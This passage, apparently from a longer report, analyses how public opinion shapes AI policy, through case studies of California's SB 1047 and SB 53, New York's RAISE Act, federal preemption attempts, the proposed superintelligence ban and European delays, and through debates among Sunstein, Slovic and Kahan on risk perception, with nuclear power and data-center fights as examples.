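Neither comparison could detect voters who oppose AI for reasons unrelated to where they live. Detecting them would require a panel survey that interviews the same people before and after the election. Researchers could compare 2024 Republican voters who gave the same answers about Trump and the cost of living in spring 2026, and check whether those more worried about AI were more likely to switch parties or stay home. Interviewers should ask separately about data centers, jobs and loss of control over AI, because a politician who learned only that concern about AI had swayed 3% of voters would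 not know whether to promise them lower bills or safety tests.

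## Whether governments act on public concern

Politicians often try to anticipate what voters will punish, so governments could act on concern about AI even though few people vote on the issue. Since 2024, American officials have rejected one popular AI safety bill, enacted weakened versions of two others, and repeatedly tried to stop states from passing more. Research on older issues gives some idea of how much public opinion usually affects such decisions.

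### Whose opinions policy follows

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected polls on 1,779 policies proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each one among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether it became law within four years. When the income groups disagreed, policy seemed to reflect the preferences of the richest group but not those of the others. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page added the positions of organized interest groups to the analysis. They concluded that affluent people and organized groups, especially businesses, had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none.

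In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that Gilens's result for income groups came from how he selected policies. Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same policies (their support has a correlation of 0.94), so to tell the groups apart, Gilens kept only the policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. An invented example shows how this can hide the influence of poorer people.

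| Policy | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 30% |

Policy B has 30 points more support than A among both the affluent and the poor, and its chance of adoption is 10 points higher. D has the same advantages over C. Policymakers therefore seem to respond to both groups. But lines fitted through all four policies show the chance of adoption rising by 4.6 points for every 10 points of affluent support, and not rising with support among the poor. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, have a better chance than C and D at the same level of support.

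In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that an advantage for policies the affluent prefer sounds much like the original finding. Enns replies that something else must explain the advantage, because policymakers rarely know how much support differs between income groups. The two agree that Gilens's data don't cover the very rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The investors and executives who fund campaigns over AI rules are far richer.

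Other critics doubt that the rich win very often. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes an early version of Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?*, which found that rich and middle-income people agree on more than 90% of policies. When they disagree, the rich win only slightly more often.

Organized opposition matters more for AI, and here the evidence is clearer. Enns used the same 1,779 policies to estimate

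log-odds of adoption = −3.82 + 3.11 × public + 2.37 × business + 1.11 × other groups

where each measure of support runs from 0 (the lowest in the data) to 1 (the highest), and "other groups" are interest groups with a mass membership. If other groups are at the midpoint, a policy with the highest public support has a 90% chance of adoption when business support is also at its highest, but only 46% when business support is at its lowest. A policy that business likes most and the public likes least has a 29% chance. Few policies are this extreme, and the equation shows associations rather than causes. Still, it suggests that both public opinion and business opposition make a large difference.

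Popular policies also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a crowded legislative calendar. In a debate on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, Page pointed out that a change favored by 80% of average Americans happens only about 40% of the time. The failure of a popular AI bill is therefore weak evidence that politicians respond less to public concern about AI than to concern about other issues.

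### Why demand can fall after a law passes

Policy also affects opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once a room is warm enough. In this model

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they have, and R is how much more they ask for.

Suppose Dana, the hypothetical nurse, wants AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10, and the current rules are at 3. Her demand for stricter rules is the difference, 4. If her state passes a law that raises strictness to 5, her demand falls to 2, although she thinks AI is as dangerous as before. If a serious accident then makes her want a strictness of 9, her demand returns to 4.

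Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defense and five kinds of social spending from the 1970s to 1991. When Congress approved more money, support for further increases fell. A drop in the share of people who want more AI regulation could therefore mean that a new law has satisfied some of them, not that they have stopped worrying.

The model applies only when a policy is clear and people notice it. Defense spending is easy to follow in the news, but AI rules are not. About three-quarters of Germans had not heard of the EU's AI rules in 2023, so they could hardly have adjusted their demands to them. When few people notice a law, politicians can take little credit for passing it and risk little blame for weakening it.

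States also differ in how closely they follow their residents' views. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) found that spending on education and welfare followed state opinion only where the legislature was highly professional. In other states, legislators followed national opinion. California and New York have full-time legislatures with large staffs, so they should be among the states that respond most to their own residents.

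### Four effects that opinion can have

Public opinion can affect AI policy in four ways:

- **Agenda:** concern leads officials to hold hearings and write bills on a subject they would otherwise ignore.
- **Permission:** support makes it safe for officials to adopt a measure they already favor.
- **Veto:** opposition makes a measure too costly to adopt, even if powerful people want it.
- **Content:** people's preferences determine what a law requires, such as independent audits instead of voluntary promises.

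When a popular law passes easily, it is hard to tell whether the public demanded it or merely allowed it. Measures on which the public and organized interests disagree provide better evidence. If the public merely allows laws, a popular bill can still fail when industry opposes it. If public opinion shapes what laws contain, amendments should bring a bill closer to what people say they want.

### California's veto and its second attempt

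SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. The American Prospect reports that an early version passed the California Senate 32 to 1, and that the initial Assembly vote in August 2024 was 41 to 9.

Polls on the bill gave very different results. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, also cites 77% support among California voters. But in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. That survey included claims that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, but no argument in favor of the bill.

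The fairest test of public support for California's SB1047 is the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The institute favors regulation, but it wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of the bill. When given arguments from both sides, 62% of likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When asked which side's arguments they agreed with, 54% chose the supporters' and 28% the opponents'. The lead shrank again, to 48% against 33%, when the poll named prominent people and groups on each side. Support might have weakened in a long public campaign, but it probably would not have disappeared.

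*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance to SB 1047 from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom argued that the bill could create a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention what voters wanted, and term limits prevented him from running for governor again.

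Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis for SB 53, a law he signed a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

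The best evidence of who shaped SB 53 is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million penalty is therefore at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to those rules.

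Nothing suggests that the public wanted these changes. Most voters AIPI polled supported SB 1047, even though the question mentioned audits. The changes reduced the burden on companies. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 mainly required a few companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, and to follow their own policies. Some trade groups still opposed it. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

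In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), Newsom justified the law by saying it protects the public while letting the industry thrive. He also said it would build public trust, so public opinion at least appeared among his reasons this time.

California has since returned to outside checks with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law brings the state closer to what people say they want in polls. McNerney, however, cited new evidence about the dangers of AI agents and inaction in Washington as reasons for the bill.

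### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill's supporters cited polling in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed it. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul justified this by saying the two states would have a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. Both governors accepted the popular idea of a safety law, but neither state kept the penalties its legislators first proposed.

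### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that voters in both parties strongly opposed the ban. The group, which campaigns for children's safety online, wanted senators to remove it from the bill.

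On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among senators. Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn argued that states needed to be able to protect children and artists until Congress did so.

Senators may have been responding to state officials and child safety groups rather than to public opinion, even though the result looks like a public veto. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected, and they had their own powers to defend. When YouGov later asked a plain question about blocking state AI laws, respondents split about evenly.

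Opponents of state AI laws tried again to ban them in late 2025, through a military spending bill, but failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then.

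In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years instead of ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) and written existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

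The audits may be an example of public opinion affecting the content of a bill, since independent checks are more popular than a ban on state laws. But Senate rules also explain the concession. The 2025 budget bill needed only a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes and therefore support from both parties.

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, 2026), and a court dispute over Colorado's AI law continued. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects states to keep their different rules after the midterms but thinks the Democratic gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

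### The proposed ban and Trump's changing statements

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic AI bill yet, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but gave it little chance in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

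The bill goes further than most Americans do, since only 30% chose a stop to development in that month's Quinnipiac poll. Its definition also covers AI that matches human abilities across many tasks, as well as AI that exceeds them, so people who support banning "superintelligence" in a poll may not support this ban.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause. The bill is therefore good evidence that AI's gravest risks had reached Congress's agenda, but weaker evidence that the public put them on it.

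President Trump's statements changed several times that fall. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On October 4, the Washington Examiner reported that he had announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's bad elements needed careful management.

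Trump may have softened his language because the midterms were approaching and most voters disapproved of his handling of AI. He may also have been responding to the summer's break-in and to warnings from AI executives. His opposition to strong regulation hardly changed. Public concern may have affected how he talked about AI's risks more than what he was willing to do about them.

### Two contrasting cases in Europe

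The European Union already had a broad AI law but delayed parts of it. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to a delay.

Voters had not asked the EU to delay its AI rules. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of Europeans said that AI in the workplace needed careful management. In 2023, only 11% of Germans called the planned rules too strict. The pressure came from executives at companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, who had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission mainly justified the delay by saying, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to follow were not ready. A delay also attracts less attention than a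 repeal, so few voters are likely to notice that it weakens a popular law.

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it repeatedly postponed them and never introduced a bill. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Of seven countries surveyed that December, Britain had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. Ministers said they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, while press reports suggested they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration.

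The two cases suggest that public support does little to prevent delay. A government can postpone a safety law and keep agreeing with the public, but it has to defend a decision to reject one.

### Which effects the record supports

| Measure | Public opinion at the time | Main source of opposition | Outcome | Stated reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 62% for, 25% against | OpenAI, investors, business groups | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | It focused on model size, not actual risk |
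| California's SB 53 | 58% of Americans wanted strict AI regulation | Technology trade groups | Newsom signed a weaker version in 2025 | It balanced safety and innovation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 80% for, in polling supporters cited | Technology companies and investors | Hochul signed a weaker version in 2025 | It matched California's standard |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Strong opposition in an advocacy group's poll | Governors, attorneys general, child safety groups | The Senate removed it in 2025 | States needed to protect residents |
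| Executive order against state AI laws | Evenly split on a plain question | States and privacy groups | Trump signed it in December 2025 | The country needed one national policy |
| Three-year override with audits | Evenly split on overriding state laws | House Democrats, unions, a safety group | It had not become law by December 2026 | Critics said it weakened protections |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 30% for stopping, 47% for slowing down | Trump and most Republicans in Congress | It had not become law by December 2026 | Trump opposed "robust regulation" |
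| Delay to the EU's AI Act | 84% wanted careful management of workplace AI | Consumer and rights groups | The EU postponed its high-risk rules | Technical standards were not ready |
| Britain's AI bill | 72% said laws would make them more comfortable | Reported pressure to stay in line with Washington | The government postponed it | Ministers wanted a broader bill |

The cases best support the idea that public opinion allows governments to act without compelling them to. Safety rules were popular in both California fights, but Newsom vetoed the bill that major companies opposed and signed SB 53, which required much less of them. The difference between the bills explains the outcomes better than any change in opinion does. Public support probably still helped SB 53, because Newsom had little reason to fear that signing it would anger voters.

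Some evidence suggests that public concern affects the legislative agenda. Bills became more ambitious as concern rose, and a ban on superintelligence would have been hard to imagine in Congress a few years earlier. But expert warnings, real incidents and better AI systems could have caused both the bills and the concern.

The evidence that public opposition can block policy is mixed. The Senate's vote is the best example, but five months later Trump used an executive order to pursue much the same goal as the rejected measure. Opposition may work better when many elected politicians have to vote in public than when one official can act alone.

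Public opinion's influence on the content of AI laws has the least evidence behind it. In California and New York, late changes brought the laws closer to what companies wanted. The audits in the 2026 federal draft and California's later law on independent assessments are exceptions, but both have plausible explanations other than public opinion.

### What a systematic comparison would show

All of these cases were prominent, which probably makes public opinion look weaker than it is. Suppose legislators introduce 100 popular AI bills. Industry ignores 80, of which 60 pass, and fights 20, of which 5 pass. Journalists mostly cover the fights, so a reader would conclude that 25% of popular bills pass, when the true figure is 65%. Newsom's record fits this pattern, since he signed over a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047.

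Researchers could avoid this problem by studying every AI bill in all 50 states over several years, including those that nobody outside the legislature noticed. They would record public support, industry opposition and the outcome for each bill, then estimate

log-odds of adoption = a + b × support + c × opposition + d × support × opposition

If public opinion can allow laws to pass but can't force them through, b should be positive and d negative, meaning that public support helps a bill, but less when industry opposes it. If the public can force through laws that industry opposes, support should help those bills as much as it helps others. Testing whether the public can block laws would require enough unpopular bills with powerful supporters, such as proposals to shield AI companies from lawsuits.

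Measuring support would be the hardest part. Two polls about SB 1047 differed by 34 points because of their wording, probably more than the real difference in support between most AI safety bills. Researchers would have to describe every bill in the same neutral style and ask about all of them in the same survey. Even then, if nearly every safety bill had between 60% and 80% support, public opinion could not explain much about which ones passed.

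Researchers could test whether public concern affects the agenda by checking whether states where concern rose fastest went on to introduce more AI bills. That would require much larger polls than most AI polls. A national sample of 1,000 people includes only about 17 from Colorado. YouGov's survey of nearly 15,000 would include about 260, enough to estimate opinion there to within 6 points but too few to detect the small year-to-year changes that most national polls find.

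## Whether public fear points policy at the wrong risks

Public opinion could lead governments to regulate small dangers from AI and neglect large ones. Scholars have argued for decades about whether this happened with chemicals, guns and nuclear power. They disagree about when a gap between public and expert opinion reflects a mistake.

### Sunstein, Slovic and Kahan on when fear is a mistake

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people who feel strong emotions think about how bad an outcome would be and too little about how likely it is. Unlike someone caught up in an availability cascade, a person who neglects probability may know that the chance is tiny and still be just as afraid.

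A cautious person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. If they would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, the probability is not affecting their decision. In one experiment, people offered no more money to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water when the risk was ten times larger.

Elected politicians have reason to respond to such fears, so Sunstein wants specialists to review proposed laws, and partly independent agencies to judge which risks are real. But he thinks governments should still take public fear into account, because it is a harm in itself and can stop people from flying or opening their mail. If information doesn't calm people but a cheap safety measure would, he thinks the government should adopt the measure. He also accepts that a democracy may overrule its specialists when its values justify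 doing so. He thinks governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders".

Slovic and Fischhoff doubt that most disagreements with experts are mistakes, since people who know how many deaths a technology causes can still object to its potential for catastrophe, the lack of consent or the unfairness of its risks. In *Risk*, Fischhoff points out that counting every death equally is also a value judgment. A society may decide that one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and statistics cannot prove that decision wrong. Experts also use judgment when they estimate risks, especially where data are scarce.

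Fischhoff does not assume that the public's standards are always right. He thinks a society needs a reason for treating catastrophes or involuntary risks as special, and he notes that people disagree about what is voluntary. Someone whose job requires flying, for example, may have little choice about it, unlike a vacationer. Opinions about whether the public worries too much can depend on who would pay for precautions. In a 1980 survey he cites, most top corporate executives said Americans were overly sensitive to risk, while 78% of the public said people were becoming more aware of risk and taking realistic precautions.

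In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan argues that emotions help people see how a risk relates to the kind of society they want. For example, some people think it is wrong to leave nuclear waste for future generations, and estimating the chance that those generations will find a solution doesn't answer that objection. Experts know more than the public about the size of a risk, but Kahan sees no reason to think they know more about which values the law should express. He doesn't want governments to follow every fear, though, because people can judge an emotion by the values behind it. He asks, for instance, whether the law should respect a patient's fear of catching HIV from a surgeon if that fear expresses condemnation of people associated with AIDS.

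The two sides clashed directly in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of a book by Sunstein by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005). They objected that when expert cost-benefit analysis removes the public's factual errors from the law, it also removes the public's ideas of a good society. They also suggested what might be the best defense of his program, that leaving those ideas out could spare a divided country a fight over whose way of life the law endorses.

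Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* that factual mistakes are still mistakes when people's values cause them. If people underestimate the chance of a reactor accident because they admire industry, a government can respect their admiration without accepting their estimate. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such views as errors of reasoning.

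Kahan's best argument against Sunstein is that information and careful thought don't reliably correct people's fears. In the nanotechnology study, feelings predicted views of the risks more strongly among people who already knew something about the technology. If people relied on feelings only when they lacked information, the link would have been weaker in this group. Kahan's research group traces a later experiment to the same debate (Cultural Cognition Project, 2016). Participants had to work out what a table of invented results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics.

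Sunstein is most convincing about cases where people misjudge the size of a risk, since hardly anyone's values require them to ignore a tenfold difference. Fischhoff and Slovic make their strongest case about the choices that remain once everyone knows the numbers. Nuclear power is a good test case because its death toll is fairly well known.

### What public fear did to nuclear power

Our World in Data estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Its figures are 2.8 for natural gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, and the nuclear figure includes deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely, but even if the nuclear figure were ten times higher, it would be about a tenth of the gas figure.

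Suppose a society counts each nuclear death 100 times as heavily as other deaths, because people dread radiation and never agreed to the risk. Nuclear power's score rises to 3.0, slightly worse than gas, but coal's score is still about eight times as high. Nuclear power would look worse than coal only if each nuclear death counted more than 800 times as heavily as other deaths. People with these values can therefore reasonably prefer gas to nuclear power, but a preference for coal is hard to defend on safety grounds.

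These rates leave out climate change, which counts against coal and gas, and the possibility of a nuclear accident worse than any so far. The choice also depends on the alternatives. Fischhoff notes that nuclear power may seem acceptable compared with other ways of generating electricity, but less so if cutting electricity use is also an option.

If fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running, it probably caused many deaths. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the United States was on its way to energy independence, with a goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, until the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear energy. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

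Blaming the accident for those deaths assumes that it stopped an expansion that would otherwise have happened. Hultman and Koomey (2013) doubt this. They point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already had serious economic problems. The decline had therefore already begun, but the accident may still have contributed to it. The other 60% of cancellations came afterwards, though some of those plants may already have been in financial trouble in 1979.

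The story that the Three Mile Island accident caused the decline of US nuclear power is easy to remember, partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, came out two weeks before the accident. Koomey finds in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* that this "received wisdom" is still widely accepted.

Fear and cost are also hard to separate. Accidents and public pressure led to stricter safety rules, which could force utilities to change designs and delay construction. Suppose a utility has borrowed $4 billion at 10% interest for a nearly finished plant. A three-year delay adds about $1.3 billion in interest, even if the new rules require no extra equipment; at 5%, it adds about $0.6 billion. The cost of a safety rule therefore depended partly on interest rates, which were high around 1980 for reasons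 that had little to do with nuclear power. In *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, Cooper considers the relationship between safety and economics the central tension in the industry's 50-year history.

A frightening accident did not have to close a nearby reactor for good. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, although its license lasted until 2034. Physics Today reports that official projections showed US nuclear capacity shrinking by 2050, and attributes this partly to cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand. Demand has since grown, and in 2024 the owner of the Three Mile Island reactor announced plans to reopen it to supply power for Microsoft's data centers.

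Public fear most likely worsened the problems of an already struggling nuclear industry. How many people died as a result depends on how many reactors utilities would otherwise have built, which historians and economists still dispute.

### What would count as a mistake about AI

Some AI harms, such as fraud, leave records that governments can compare with their rules. Human extinction has no such record, and experts disagree about its likelihood. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Fischhoff argues that without credible data, an expert's assessment is entirely a matter of judgment. A regulator who calls public fear of extinction exaggerated is therefore comparing it with other people's opinions rather than a measured risk.

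Sunstein's idea of reflective values suggests a more useful definition of "wrong". A policy targets the wrong risk if the public would choose a different target after understanding the best available evidence, without changing its values. Suppose one patient opposes AI in hospitals because he thinks it misses more tumors than doctors do. If it misses fewer, he is mistaken. Another patient wants a person to tell her that she has cancer, however accurate the AI is, so evidence about accuracy would not show that she is wrong.

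Kahan's gun control experiment suggests that this definition will be hard to apply, because people may reject evidence that conflicts with their group's views. Researchers could give people with different politics the same evidence about AI and time to discuss it. If every group changed its priorities in the same direction, the original priorities probably rested partly on a factual mistake. If the groups moved further apart, more evidence alone would be unlikely to settle the dispute.

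Kahan suggests presenting evidence in ways that fit several groups' values at once. His example is tradable pollution permits, which helped people who favor markets and people who favor collective action agree on how to reduce air pollution. Supporters of AI safety tests could similarly describe the tests as both a check on powerful companies and a protection for national security. Kahan admits that it is an open question whether this strategy can succeed.

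Sunstein also makes an exception, which could matter for AI, when nobody can assign probabilities. He then considers it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of developing superintelligence is extinction, and the worst outcome of banning it is slower medical progress, this rule favors a ban. But a ban might also end in extinction, for example through a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. The worst outcomes would then be equally bad, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either option.

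### Too many limits or too few

Strict limits on AI could cost lives that nobody notices, just as nobody who died from coal smoke could trace the death to a canceled reactor. Suppose a testing requirement delays a system that detects sepsis, and 10,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. If the requirement also makes it less likely that AI will kill all 8 billion people on Earth, it saves more lives on average than it costs as long as it reduces that chance by more than

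10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000

or 1 in 800,000. This threshold is so low that almost any rule would pass if its supporters could simply claim that it made extinction slightly less likely. A testing requirement for a sepsis detector probably has no effect on extinction risk. A rule that drove developers of powerful systems to a country with weaker safeguards could even increase the risk. Supporters therefore need to explain how a rule would prevent a catastrophe, which is easier for tests of the most capable systems than for broad limits on AI.

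The opposite error is complacency. Sunstein warns that people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as zero, and he thinks governments should protect people from dangers they wrongly ignore. Attitudes to extinction look more like complacency than panic, since Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought it had a real chance of happening but gave it a low priority. Familiar chatbots may add to the complacency, because using a chatbot they can close at any time gives people little reason to fear a system they could not shut down.

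People may give extinction a low priority even if they have considered how likely it is. Fischhoff suggests that people put effort into problems when they think they can make a difference, and may deliberately ignore major ones when they think they can't. Coleman and colleagues found that people thought ordinary citizens could do little to reduce the risk of extinction. If Fischhoff is right, showing people an effective way to help might do more to get them involved than frightening them.

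### Whether fights over data centers crowd out safety rules

Opposition to data centers is the best recent test of whether concern about one part of AI displaces policy on another. In November 2026, local voters chose to restrict data centers almost everywhere the question was on the ballot, while Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. Because legislators have limited time, they might satisfy worried voters by restricting data centers and leave the most capable AI systems unregulated. But local fights might also draw people into AI policy and lead them to demand safety rules.

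Safety's share of legislators' attention can fall even as they spend more time on it, so a falling share would not prove that other concerns had displaced safety. Suppose a legislature spends 20 hours a year on AI, half of them on safety rules. If anger about data centers raises the total to 100 hours and safety's share falls to 20%, legislators spend 20 hours on safety instead of 10.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect, but it gives little sign that public concern about one AI risk displaces attention to another. California and New York both enacted safety laws for developers of the most powerful models while opposition to data centers was rising quickly, and the known pressure to weaken those laws came from the technology industry, not from campaigns against data centers. Hoes and Gilardi also found no clear distraction effect in their experiments, although they tested whether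 stories about extinction distract people from present harms, not the reverse.

There is also little evidence that fights over data centers build support for safety rules. In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, opposition to local data centers grew without a matching rise in negative views of AI. Some politicians have taken up both causes, but that doesn't show that voters connect them. Senator Sanders, for example, called for a national pause on building data centers in December 2025, nine months before he introduced the proposed ban on superintelligence.

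Limits on data centers might slow the development of powerful AI, which needs enormous computing power. But a town that rejects a data center may only send it elsewhere. Fischhoff describes a study of pollution controls that replaced a few large mercury polluters with many smaller ones, without reducing the total amount released. Local bans could likewise change where companies train their models without limiting how capable those models become.

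People may also fight data centers because they have no other way to vote on AI. Fischhoff imagines someone who opposes using more energy, but officials ask this person only which energy source to develop. Unable to raise the real objection, the person may attack every proposal and seem unreasonable. A voter who wants AI development to slow down but can vote only on rezoning land for a data center is in much the same position. The local votes therefore don't show that people consider data centers more dangerous than advanced AI.

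Comparing towns that narrowly approved restrictions with towns that narrowly rejected them would be a good test of displacement, but too few restrictions were defeated in 2026. Researchers could instead interview residents before and after a local vote, and compare them with residents of similar towns that vote later. If restrictions displace safety rules, residents should become less willing to campaign for tests of advanced AI once their town has acted. If local fights build support for those rules, residents should become more willing, especially those who took part in the local campaign.
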